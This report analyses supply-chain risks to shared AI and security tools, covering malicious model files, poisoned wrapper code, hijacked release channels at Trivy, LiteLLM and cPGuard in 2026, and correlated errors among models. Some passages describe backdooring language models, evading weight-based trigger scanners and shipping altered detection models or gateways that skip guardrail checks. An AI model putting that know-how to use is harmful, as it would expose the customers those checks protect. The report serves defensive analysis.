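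In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, using only the models' weights. An attacker who knew about the method could train a model to defeat it. In eight models trained that way, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the weights but no longer ranked first overall.

All of these scanners need access to the model, and most need the weights. A company that buys a cloud guardrail or a closed endpoint product has neither, so it has to rely on the vendor to scan the model.

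### Model files that run code

An attacker can also use a model file to break into the computer that opens it, without changing any of the model's verdicts. The danger of the pickle format is well known, and some machine-learning libraries now offer alternatives billed as safe. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examines two of them: the "safe mode" in Keras, a popular library for neural networks, and Skops, a format for simpler models.

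Both describe the model in JSON, a text format that holds only data, but the description names the pieces of code the library should use to rebuild the model. If the library doesn't check those names strictly, a malicious file can make it call a function unrelated to machine learning, such as one that runs system commands.

Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, three in each product, that each let a model file run code of the attacker's choice. In one case, Keras ignored the safe-mode setting without warning when the file used an older format. The developers have fixed all six, but Keras versions from 2023 were still getting more downloads than most newer ones, so many users won't have the fixes. Google's security team told the researchers that a truly safe mode isn't possible in Python because "models are code".

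If a security vendor opens such a file, the code runs on the vendor's own machines. If the vendor ships the file, the code also runs on customers' machines, potentially with all the privileges of a malware detector. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* adds that the code could interfere with the product's update mechanism to stop legitimate updates from installing, which would also block a fix.

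Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, runs several scanners on uploaded files. With the site's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a demonstration of each vulnerability several weeks after the details became public. The site labelled three of the files unsafe and two safe, and never finished checking the sixth. Both files labelled safe were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. The site also labelled some harmless models unsafe because they contained a layer that can hold custom code.

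Labels like these affect how careful people are. In a survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, average comfort with loading a shared Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when safe mode was on, and the number worried about hidden code fell from 44 to 8. The sample was small, but the change was large, and most of the reassurance was unjustified at the time.

### Altering the files around an intact model

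A model usually comes with wrapper code, which prepares its input and processes its output, and settings files that the wrapper reads. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered only these files and left the model's weights unchanged. Their wrapper compares itself with values stored in the settings and changes the model's answer only if everything matches. A reviewer who checks either file alone may see nothing suspicious.

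The researchers tried this with 15 language and vision-language models, and the switch worked every time the conditions were met. For the five models in their main tests, the altered answer appeared in 91% to 100% of cases. Scores on six of seven benchmark tasks changed by less than two percentage points, so an accuracy test probably wouldn't have revealed the tampering. The exception was image captioning, where the inserted text lowered the score.

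Arif and colleagues are concerned that companies verify a model's weights but leave the wrapper and settings unprotected. They don't claim that the programming is new, and any code that handles a model's output can change it. The wrapper needs a secret key when it runs, so the attacker must get that key onto the machine as well as getting someone to install the files. That would be easier for an insider than for a stranger who publishes a model online. The researchers used only harmless changes, such as inserting a notice.

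Four partial defences, including a digital signature that covered the model but not the wrapper or the settings, reduced the attack's success rate to between 68% and 82%. It is unclear why that signature would reduce the rate at all, so the results for the defences are hard to interpret. A signature over the whole package blocks the attack, but only if the tampering happens after signing.

The same problem would apply to a guardrail classifier, though Arif and colleagues didn't test one. Anyone who can raise the classifier's blocking threshold in a settings file can let harmful prompts through without changing the weights, so even a perfect backdoor scanner would find nothing wrong with the model. The vendor has to check the wrapper, the settings and the code that loads the model as well as the weights, and test them together in the form customers receive.

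### How flagged models spread

Unsafe models can also spread far beyond the page where they were first published. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code on GitHub for 16,977 Hugging Face models that had been flagged in a database run by the security company Protect AI. They found 3,757 of them, or 22%, in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories.

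These counts overstate the danger somewhat. A flagged model isn't necessarily malicious, and the one that appeared most often, with 976 mentions, was a Hugging Face test model that developers mainly use for automated checks. Nguyen and colleagues therefore excluded test files when they examined how developers load the models, which left 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories. In the most common libraries, they found 553 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that exposed the program to the problem described in the warning. The loading function had no suitable safeguard in 272 of these, and developers had left out or switched off an available one in another 261.

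None of the recurring code patterns included a check of the model's provenance. The method is designed to find the most common patterns, so it could miss checks that only a few projects make, but provenance checks are evidently not routine. All the warnings in this part of the study concerned unsafe loading or execution, not backdoors. The study covered open-source projects, and commercial security vendors may be more careful.

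Developers had built 419 new models from 136 of the flagged ones, and 43 of the new models also carried a warning. Flagged models also appeared in 1,239 web applications hosted on Hugging Face. One flagged model, which classifies the sentiment of a text, had more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 repositories and 82 of the web applications, and developers had adapted it into 24 other models. Five of the repositories also distribute it inside container images, which are ready-to-run software packages, so an organisation that installs one of these images may be running the model without knowing it.

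## Taking over the vendor's release and update channel

Customers' machines install what the vendor's update channel offers, often within hours and without anyone on the customer's side approving it. An attacker who can publish new versions in the vendor's name can therefore reach those machines without poisoning any data or getting a bad model past the vendor's tests.

The client software that fetches and installs updates can't tell the vendor from someone who has the vendor's credentials (the passwords, keys and access tokens that staff and automated systems use to log in). The customer's firewall doesn't help much either, because it has to let the vendor's updates through.

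Attackers can occasionally take over an update channel without the vendor's credentials. In August 2026, an attacker diverted internet traffic meant for the company behind Virtualizor, a tool for managing virtual servers, to their own server. Virtualizor's *Security Incident* says the diversion lasted about 33 hours and confirms that there was a malicious update package. The diverted connections showed no warning because the attacker had obtained a valid certificate for the company's domains. In that year's attacks on security and AI tools, however, the intruders generally published with the vendors' own credentials.

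### Trivy, February and March 2026

Trivy, an open-source scanner made by Aqua Security, checks software for components with known security flaws and is not an AI model. Many organisations run it in their build pipelines, the automated jobs that test and package software whenever a developer changes it. On the code-hosting site GitHub, they can add it as a ready-made step called a GitHub Action. A build pipeline often holds the passwords for cloud accounts and for publishing the finished software, so a malicious tool running in the pipeline can steal them.

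Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when intruders exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub automation and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some that the intruders then used to keep their access.

At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers altered 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's main GitHub Action, trivy-action, and all seven tags of setup-trivy, which installs the scanner. A version tag is a label that determines which code a customer's pipeline gets when it requests a particular version. Anyone with enough control over the project can move the label to different code. Customers who had deliberately stayed on an old version therefore received the attackers' code the next time their pipelines ran. At the same time,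 the attackers used a compromised service account to start Trivy's normal release process, which published a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4.

Customers had little reason to notice the tampering. The attackers had copied the author's name, date and description from each original change onto its replacement. The altered actions stole credentials first and then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered versions, which Aqua suspects the attackers locked after altering them. Close inspection would have shown signs of forgery, since the replacements lacked GitHub's signature and some were dated 2021 although they built on code from March 2026. Customers who had pinned the action to a fingerprint of the exact code, rather than to a tag, would not have received the altered copy.

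Aqua says the Trivy team identified and contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC, but some customers could still receive malicious code for about nine hours after that. The scanner was compromised from 18:22 to 21:42, setup-trivy for about four hours, and trivy-action for almost 12 hours, until 05:40 the next morning.

At about 16:00 UTC on 22 March, the attackers published two more malicious versions as Docker container images, and later that day they made some of Aqua's internal code repositories public. Both actions showed that they had regained access after the containment effort.

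Aqua reports no indication that the attack affected its commercial products. This is Aqua's own finding, although it hired the incident-response company Sygnia to help investigate. Aqua builds those products on separate systems, with separate secrets and signing. It also deliberately keeps their copy of Trivy behind the open-source version and puts it through a security review. The delay alone would have offered good protection against a malicious release that was available for only a few hours.

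### From Trivy to Checkmarx and LiteLLM

Some credentials in a build pipeline let their holder publish software. An attacker who steals them can move from one vendor's customers to those customers' own customers.

According to the network-security company Akamai, the attackers appear to have done this on 23 March, when they used stolen credentials to push malicious updates to KICS. KICS is another security scanner, made by Checkmarx, that looks for mistakes in the files describing a company's cloud systems. The threat-intelligence company SOCRadar also lists Checkmarx's code-editor extensions on the OpenVSX marketplace among the products hit on 23 and 24 March.

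Checkmarx was compromised again a month later. OpenVPN's *This Week in Cybersecurity* reports that on 22 April attackers released malicious versions of Checkmarx's KICS images, its GitHub Actions and two extensions for Microsoft's VS Code editor. It links the attackers to TeamPCP, the group that Akamai blames for the Trivy attack. The Trivy malware also contained TeamPCP's name. Aqua says this could be a false flag, but finds the attribution plausible because the code resembled the group's earlier tools.

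The March attack next reached LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that lets a company's applications use models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others through a single interface. LiteLLM's build process had installed the malicious version of the security tool Trivy, which gave the attackers a way in. On 24 March they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* identifies as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. These were live for about 40 minutes.

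The security company CloudSEK later estimated that the attack might have exposed 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. The headline of Ofonagoro (2026), *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, presents the exposure as fact, but the summary below it says only that the releases "may have exposed" credentials. The figures are CloudSEK's reconstruction of who could have been affected, not a count of confirmed thefts. They average about 174 pipelines per organisation, so the pipeline figure is a poor guide to the number of separate victims.

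### LiteLLM again, October 2026

LiteLLM's second compromise was a separate attack that began with the company's own mistake. On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company quickly spotted the file, removed it and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but failed to cancel the master key. Wang (2026) describes in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* how that key led to three stolen GitHub tokens and then to the malicious release.

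An unidentified attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days after the leak. They took a GitHub token from the agent system that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The agents needed it only to propose code changes, but nobody had restricted it to that, so it gave the attacker control of every repository. Within minutes they had run jobs that stole two engineers' tokens, and then deleted the records. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) describes the traces of those jobs that the security company Socket found. The attacker waited 11 days after running the jobs before releasing anything.

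LiteLLM's usual release rules would have made the last step harder. An authorised engineer had to start each release, and a special account locked to a physical device in the office had to approve it. But that week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, because it wanted to release updates more often. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it, as *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) also reported. Requiring two people offers little protection if one intruder can hold both people's tokens.

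The attacker redirected LiteLLM's release process to a lookalike repository containing malicious code. The official pipeline then built and signed that code, according to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026). A customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (2026), the malicious version appeared on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages, at 11:39 UTC on 21 October. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it 27 minutes later, and PyPI blocked it at 13:23, 77 minutes after the report. The Docker images appeared at 11:46 and stayed available under their usual names until 14:20.

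*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. This overstates the number of victims, probably by a lot, since automated pipelines may download the same package many times a day. Once installed, the malware ran whenever any Python program started, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. It installed a backdoor and collected cloud passwords, along with the AI provider keys that customers had stored in the gateway. About four and a half hours after the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to find out which of Amazon's AI models they could use.

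### cPGuard, November 2026

cPGuard is a security suite for Linux web servers that OPSSHIELD sells to hosting companies and other server operators. It runs as root, the account with full control of the machine.

Of the products in these incidents, cPGuard is the closest to a shared AI security component because its malware scanner can use machine learning. OPSSHIELD's *Virus Scanner Overview* describes signature matching and an optional "AI Scanner" that evaluates files with machine-learning heuristics. According to OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard AI Scanner* (2025), the product scores each file for risk and passes only the suspicious ones to the machine-learning models. Customers can leave the AI Scanner off, so some servers in the attack may not have been using it.

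Duggan (2026), in *cPGuard's Own Update Channel Shipped a Root Backdoor to About 2,950 Servers*, gives OPSSHIELD's timeline of the attack. The attacker began probing the company's billing site at 15:38 UTC on 1 November, and within an hour had registered as a customer under a false name and ordered a free trial. That evening they installed the trial on their own server to study how cPGuard communicates with OPSSHIELD's licensing system. cPGuard flagged and banned them twice, but by 22:58 they could run commands on the billing and licensing server. Between 02:04 and 02:09 on 2 November they used a stolen key to upload fake updates, which customers' servers began installing at 02:08.

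By 03:20, the fake update had run as root on 2,946 servers. A company spokesperson later gave that count, according to *The tool guarding your web server let the attacker in* (Heaton, 2026).

The logged installation times give a compromise window of 72 minutes, but OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026), its first notice on the attack, fits this poorly. It says the company detected the attack within 12 hours, and its example update log shows five of the fake versions installing one after another between 02:46 and 12:46. A different time zone would shift those times but wouldn't spread them over ten hours. The entries may be purely illustrative, but a customer still shouldn't assume that an update that arrived after 03:20 was safe.

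The attack took about ten hours from first probe to fake update, and OPSSHIELD thinks this speed reflects attackers' use of AI tools (Zorz, 2026, *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*). That is plausible, but speed alone doesn't prove it, since the attacker may have prepared beforehand. OPSSHIELD also doesn't yet know how the attacker got the key to its update storage.

The fake update collected password hashes, root's SSH files (which control logins between machines), database passwords and the administrator's command history. It also left a hidden way to regain root access. It uploaded the stolen data to OPSSHIELD's own licensing server, where the attacker picked it up. Alum (2026) points out in *cPGuard Update Hijack* that a firewall rule that trusts the vendor's servers would not have flagged this upload. OPSSHIELD initially estimated that the attacker had retrieved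 32 files, each from a different customer's server, according to The Hacker News' *cPGuard Update Channel Hijacked to Backdoor Linux Servers and Collect Password Hashes* (2026). That is about 1% of the servers that ran the update, but it counts only the files known to have been retrieved. The attacker also copied three of OPSSHIELD's cloud servers and the details of about 7,900 billing accounts.

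### Replacing credentials after a breach

Stolen passwords and keys keep working after the malicious version is removed, until somebody replaces them. The repaired cPGuard deletes the backdoor, but OPSSHIELD also told customers who might have run the script to replace their server and database passwords, cloud keys and SSH keys, and to remove the old SSH keys from every other system that accepted them. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore similarly told users of Trivy and LiteLLM to treat every secret the malicious version could reach as exposed. They had to act quickly. In October, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins less than three hours after PyPI blocked the package.

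The vendor also has to replace its own credentials, and missing even one can let the attacker back in. An intruder with one working credential may be able to read others, perhaps including the replacements for those just cancelled. LiteLLM's attacker went from one key to the owner's token and from there to two engineers' tokens. A vendor therefore needs to know what each credential gives access to, and should ideally cancel them all at once or switch off its automated releases until it has finished. After the second intrusion, Aqua Security locked down all the automation, service accounts and tokens across its open-source projects.

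Aqua also began to move away from long-lived tokens, which remain valid until somebody cancels them. This would help with mistakes like LiteLLM's. If LiteLLM's master key had expired within a month, it would have been useless by October. But an attacker already inside the system that issues short-lived credentials can get new ones, and OPSSHIELD's attacker needed only a few hours.

Some vendors also hold keys to their customers' machines. cPGuard has a support feature that adds an OPSSHIELD key to a customer's server so that the company's staff can log in. An attacker who obtained the matching private key could log in to all those servers without sending out an update. OPSSHIELD is removing the keys as a precaution.

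### What each attacker gained

| Incident | Source of publishing access | Compromise window | Reported reach | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy, 19 March | A stolen token, then credentials the vendor failed to replace | 3 h 20 min for the scanner, almost 12 h for trivy-action | Any pipeline that ran an altered version | Secrets from build pipelines |
| LiteLLM, 24 March | Its build process ran the malicious Trivy | About 40 min | 2,500 organisations possibly exposed | Customers' credentials |
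| LiteLLM, 21 October | A leaked key that nobody cancelled | 1 h 44 min on PyPI, 2 h 34 min for Docker images | About 49,000 downloads | Cloud and AI-provider keys, plus a backdoor |
| cPGuard, 2 November | A stolen key to the update storage | 72 min by the logged times | About 2,950 servers | Password hashes and other secrets, plus root access |

The figures for reach measure different things, so they can't show which attack was the largest. The cPGuard figure is the most reliable because it counts servers that ran the attacker's code with full privileges. But the Trivy attack may have been more valuable to the attackers, because the stolen credentials let them into other vendors' release channels.

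All four attacks stole credentials, and none is known to have changed what a scanner detects. An attacker can use stolen credentials immediately and against almost any customer, while a weakened detector helps only if the attacker also gets malware onto the machines it protects.

### Sending out an altered detection model

An attacker with the same access could deliver a detection model with a hidden weakness. Nobody has reported such an attack, so this is an inference from the incidents and from the laboratory experiments on altered models.

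An attacker in control of a channel like cPGuard's would put an altered model into an otherwise normal update, and customers' machines would install it as they installed the fake versions. Altering the model would be harder than delivering it. The attacker would need a copy of the current model, which might be on the vendor's servers, and would have to retrain it to pass files with a chosen trigger. They could also leave the model alone and change the code or settings around it, as Arif and colleagues did in their experiments. In a product that also uses signatures, deleting the signature for one piece of malware might be easier still. Altering only cPGuard's model would mostly help an attacker who uses new malware, because the AI Scanner checks only files that the product has already judged suspicious, and known malware would still match a signature.

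If a company runs its guardrail classifier through a gateway, an altered version of the gateway could skip the check for certain requests. The classifier itself would be unchanged and would still pass any test the company gave it.

Changes like these would probably be harder to notice than the real attacks. The malicious cPGuard update left files on customers' servers, and OPSSHIELD could publish a list of what to look for. An altered model wouldn't need to add a new program or send data out, and it would still detect almost everything else. Researchers who inspect new releases for malicious code, as somebody did within half an hour in the October LiteLLM attack, would have much less to find in a file of slightly different weights.

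But the attacker would need the weakness to last. The vendor's next model would overwrite the altered one unless the attacker could change that too, by staying in the release channel or corrupting an earlier step of the vendor pipeline. The cPGuard attacker, who went from first probe to fake update in about ten hours, probably had too little time to study a model, alter it and test the result. Trivy's attackers had longer, keeping some of their access for about three weeks before they published anything, and LiteLLM's attackers controlled every repository for 11 days.

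## Why customers fail together and how large the loss can be

When customers share a security component, more of them can fail at the same time, so one compromise can do more damage, even if sharing doesn't make any single customer less safe.

### A worked example

Suppose that 1,000 companies each run a malware detector that has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the detectors have nothing in common, about ten companies have a failure in an average year, with a standard deviation of about 3. More than 20 would have a failure in the same year less than once in 500 years.

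Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same detector, which also has a 1% chance of failing each year. The average is still ten failures a year, but in 99 years out of 100 no company has a failure, and in the other year all 1,000 do. The table adds a case in between, with five separate vendors that have 200 customers each.

| Arrangement | Average failures a year | Standard deviation | Chance of any failure in a year | Customers hit by one failure |
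|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate detectors | 10 | 3 | Almost 100% | 1 |
| Five vendors | 10 | 44 | 4.9% | 200 |
| One vendor | 10 | 99 | 1% | 1,000 |

If companies are split evenly among five vendors instead of all using one, a failure somewhere is about five times as likely, but each failure affects only a fifth of the companies. The damage is limited this way only if the five vendors don't all license the same engine.

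Each company's own risk is 1% in every row, so a company that considers only itself has no reason to avoid the most popular vendor. The extra harm comes from the timing, because the specialists who clean up after break-ins may cope with ten cases spread over a year but not with 1,000 in a week. Similarly, an insurer that collected enough premiums to cover ten claims may be unable to pay 1,000.

Even a slight tendency to fail together matters when there are many customers. If each of n customers fails with probability p, and any two customers' failures have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of failures is n·p(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. With 1,000 customers and p = 0.01, a correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 10. A correlation that weak would be hard to notice between two customers, but its effect adds up over almost 500,000 pairs.

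The example assumes that a shared vendor is no safer than a company on its own, which may understate the vendor's security. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) points out that a provider serving many small banks may protect them better than they could themselves, because it can afford specialists. If the shared vendor's chance of failure were 0.2%, the average would fall from ten failures a year to two, but the worst year would still have 1,000.

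Common-mode failures have already happened. Blueprint's *Rising cyber threats pose serious concerns for financial stability*, which carries an analysis by the International Monetary Fund, describes a 2023 ransomware attack on one cloud provider that caused simultaneous outages at 60 American credit unions. CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024 had a much wider effect, though no attacker was involved.

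### When two detectors miss the same threat

A company can run two detectors in the hope that one will catch what the other misses. How often both miss depends on their separate miss rates, pA and pB, and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√( pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB) )

The first term is how often two detectors would both miss a threat if their errors were unrelated. The second is how much more often they both miss one because they tend to make the same mistakes. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses it to study pairs of language models that check the same factual claims.

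If two detectors each miss 5% of threats and their errors are independent, both miss 0.25% of threats, or one in 400. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, both miss about 2.6%, or one in 38. The second detector then catches fewer than half of the threats the first one misses, compared with 95% when the errors are independent.

Even a moderate correlation can make a weaker second detector useless. The joint miss rate can't exceed the better detector's miss rate, so the correlation ρ can't reach 1 when the two rates differ. For detectors that miss 5% and 10% of threats, ρ can be at most about 0.69, and at that value the weaker detector catches nothing that the better one misses.

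The formula also gives an average over the threats used to measure the miss rates, but an attacker doesn't choose threats at random. Two products that share an engine may get quite different results in ordinary tests, yet a backdoor in the engine would affect both, and a low correlation in those tests would not reveal that risk. An attacker who owns copies of both products can also keep changing a file until neither detects it.

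### Why models make the same mistakes

Detectors tend to make the same mistakes when vendors build them from the same material, such as the same base model or labels from the same antivirus engines. Customers of a single product share all its weaknesses. In 2019, for example, researchers found one general way to get many different malicious files past Cylance's machine-learning antivirus product.

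Language models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. Each model answered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

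Kim and colleagues found that models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or shared a basic design. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers allowed for those two factors. The best products may therefore be the most alike, which is a problem for customers who want both quality and variety.

A model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A customer who bought both for variety would have gained almost nothing and had no way to know it.

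These percentages can't be used directly in the formula for two detectors. A detector usually gives one of only two verdicts, in which case two detectors that are both wrong about a file always agree. The relevant measure for detectors is how often they are wrong about the same files.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions and finds that their errors have correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. But forecasting makes errors look more alike than they are. If three good forecasters each give an event a 10% chance and it happens, all three have a large error in the same direction, though none made a mistake. Some of the models may also have seen some answers in training.

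The experiment by Gorbett and colleagues is closer to what a detector does. They had 15 openly available models judge whether claims were true or false, and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. With one method of reading a verdict from a model's internal activity, the errors of two models from the same family had a correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.26 for models from different families.

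However, mixing families hardly reduced shared errors. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With a second method, mixing families again lowered the correlation, from 0.42 to 0.35, but slightly raised the rate of shared errors, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the user's choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

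None of these three studies tested a malware detector or a guardrail classifier. Many guardrail classifiers are language models, so the results probably apply to them reasonably well. A malware detector that learns from the properties of files is a different kind of model, and its errors could be more or less correlated than those in the studies.

### The monoculture argument

A farmer who plants a single variety of a crop, a monoculture, risks losing the whole harvest to one disease. Computer scientists have borrowed the term for computers that all run the same software. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer thinks Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use it this way, at a conference in 1997.

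The best-known version of the argument is *CyberInsecurity*, a 2003 report on Microsoft by Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues. Most of the world's computers ran Windows, so one flaw could put a large share of them at risk. According to the extract in *The Cost of Principle* (2003), the report warned that critical infrastructure could be "disrupted in a single blow" unless society came to depend less on one vendor's operating system. It concluded that "the goal must be to break the monoculture."

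The same reasoning applies to a shared detector, perhaps more strongly. Attackers have good reason to put more effort into bypassing a popular detector than one that protects a single company, because the same work gives them thousands of targets instead of one.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, argue that monoculture can do harm even without an attack or fault. They consider employers who rank job applicants. Each employer might choose better with a shared algorithm than with its own judgement, but if they all use the algorithm, they can make worse choices as a group. If the algorithm underrates an applicant, even employers who would have rated that applicant higher on their own make the same mistake.

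Kim and colleagues simulated something similar with real résumés. Each of 20 firms picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants in that model's ranking. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%.

The size of the overall loss is less clear. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss of welfare in one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk. It leaves the question open for other models of monoculture.

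Neither hiring result carries over well to security, because two banks can block the same criminal but two employers can't hire the same person. The hiring models also have no attacker looking for a mistake that every employer makes. The older argument about a single blow is more relevant to shared detectors.

### What a second product costs

Spreading customers across vendors can increase the average number of victims if the alternative product is less secure. Suppose 1,000 companies use a vendor with a 0.5% yearly chance of compromise, and half of them move to a vendor with a 2% chance. The most companies that one compromise can hit falls from 1,000 to 500. But the average number of victims rises from five a year to 12.5, and most of them are companies that moved. A regulator worried about disasters might accept that trade-off, but the companies that moved would be worse off.

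A company that runs two detectors side by side faces a similar choice. Suppose its first detector misses 5% of threats. It could add a second from the same family that also misses 5%, with a correlation of 0.36 between their misses, or one from a different family that misses 8%, with a correlation of 0.26. With the first option, 1.96% of threats get past both detectors, and with the second, 1.94%. The higher miss rate of the detector from a different family cancels almost all the benefit of the lower correlation.

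Two detectors also raise more false alarms than one if the company blocks whatever either flags. Each has its own update channel, often with full privileges on the company's machines. If each channel has a 1% yearly chance of delivering malicious code, a company that uses both has about a 2% chance of receiving some. The attackers who took over release channels in 2026 wanted credentials, and a second scanner would have given them another channel for stealing them.

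A second detector therefore helps against missed threats and against a backdoor in the first detector, but makes a malicious update more likely. A company could get much of the benefit with less risk by running the second detector on a separate machine that holds no passwords and only scans copies of files.

### A simulation of one vendor's fall

Leytes's simulation has 60 AI vendors and 220 banks. The average bank uses about 11 vendors, and the largest vendor serves 194 banks. Most runs begin with one infected vendor and then repeat three steps for 25 to 30 simulated days.

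1. *Vendor infection.* Each day, an infected vendor has a 10% chance of infecting each other vendor that shares at least one bank with it. It also has an 18% chance of recovering, after which it is immune.

2. *Bank impairment.* Each bank has an impairment score between 0 and 1. An infected vendor may raise a customer's score by between 0.10 and 0.35 a day. This is more likely if the bank depends heavily on AI or runs much of it through that vendor.

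3. *Interbank losses.* When a bank's score reaches 0.4, it passes losses on to the banks that have financial exposure to it. A bank defaults once the losses it receives exceed 94% of the capital that regulators require it to hold.

The table gives average results. Leytes counts a bank as impaired if its score reaches 0.3.

| Starting point | Banks impaired, of 220 | Loss, in billions of dollars |
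|---|---|---|
| One top vendor | 128 | 1,612 |
| One top vendor, with patch latency doubled | 152 | 2,342 |
| Two top vendors at once | 187 | 3,021 |
| One mid-ranking vendor | 71 | 194 |
| One minor vendor | 12 | 0 |
| Ten minor vendors at once | About 27 | Almost 0 |

About eight banks default when a top vendor fails, and the loss is roughly 3% of all the banks' assets. Leytes concludes from the contrast between 128 and 27 impaired banks that vendor concentration causes the extreme losses, and that the number of vendors matters much less.

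### Does the simulation hold up?

All the data are synthetic. Leytes generated the vendors, the banks and the links between them from statistical distributions, and warns against reading any figure as a forecast for a real institution, so the $1.6 trillion does not estimate the cost of a real attack. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells banks software for detecting fraud and money laundering. The company has an interest in the subject, although a call for tighter supervision of large vendors would not obviously help it.

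The rule for how vendors infect one another is the weakest part. In the simulation, two vendors need only have a customer in common. An average vendor shares a bank with about 41 others, so Leytes calculates that each infected vendor would infect 22.8 more:

R₀ = αk/γ = 0.10 × 41 / 0.18 ≈ 22.8

Here α is the daily chance of infecting a given neighbour, k is the number of neighbours and γ is the daily chance of recovery. An infection spreads whenever R₀ is above 1. The formula somewhat overstates R₀ because it counts repeat infections of the same neighbour by the same vendor. Correcting for that gives about 16, which is still far above 1.

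Real attacks don't spread like this. The 2026 attackers got from Trivy to LiteLLM because LiteLLM's build process ran Trivy, and whether the two shared customers didn't matter. Leytes acknowledges that real spread depends on shared code and login systems, but the assumption has a large effect on the results. When the attack starts at a top vendor, an average of 43 of the 60 vendors are infected at the peak, so the 128 impaired banks result from an attack that reaches most of the vendors.

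The result for ten minor vendors is hard to reconcile with the simulation's rules. The largest vendor serves 88% of the banks, so nearly every other vendor shares a customer with it. If all ten infected vendors did, the largest vendor would have a 65% chance of being infected on the first day and about a 99% chance over the whole run. Most of those runs should therefore have ended much like the ones that started among the largest vendors. Leytes doesn't explain why they didn't, and may have used different settings. Until somebody resolves this, the contrast between 128 and 27 is poor evidence for the claim about concentration.

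Other choices in the simulation probably make its loss estimates too low. It has no detection delay, so a vendor can begin to recover on the first day, before anyone would have noticed a well-hidden attack. Vendors recover after an average of 5.6 days, less than half the average patch latency of about 12.6 days in Leytes's own dataset.

In the table, doubling patch latency raises the number of impaired banks by 19% and the average loss by 45%. These figures don't support Leytes's further claims that the number of impaired banks grows in proportion to patch latency and that losses grow faster still, with each extra day of delay adding more loss than the last. The increases may be this small partly because more than half of the banks are already impaired, which leaves fewer to add. Quicker repairs still reduce the loss.

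Finally, the simulation treats every kind of attack alike. An outage, a data theft and a backdoor in a fraud model all raise a bank's impairment score in the same way, although a backdoor might affect only a handful of payments. The simulation's dollar figures currently reflect mostly its assumptions, but its three steps could be useful to a supervisor who had real customer lists and a better rule for how a compromise spreads between vendors.

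### What real attacks have cost

The best evidence on how losses spread from company to company comes from NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence released in June 2017. It entered through accounting software that companies in Ukraine used for tax reports, then spread through the networks of multinationals with Ukrainian offices. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs.

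*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identified eight large listed companies that the malware hit directly and that reported combined losses of $1.8 billion. It then compared 233 customers of those companies with similar firms that had no such supplier. The customers' annual profits fell by 1.3% of their assets, or about $7.3 billion in total, which is four times the direct losses.

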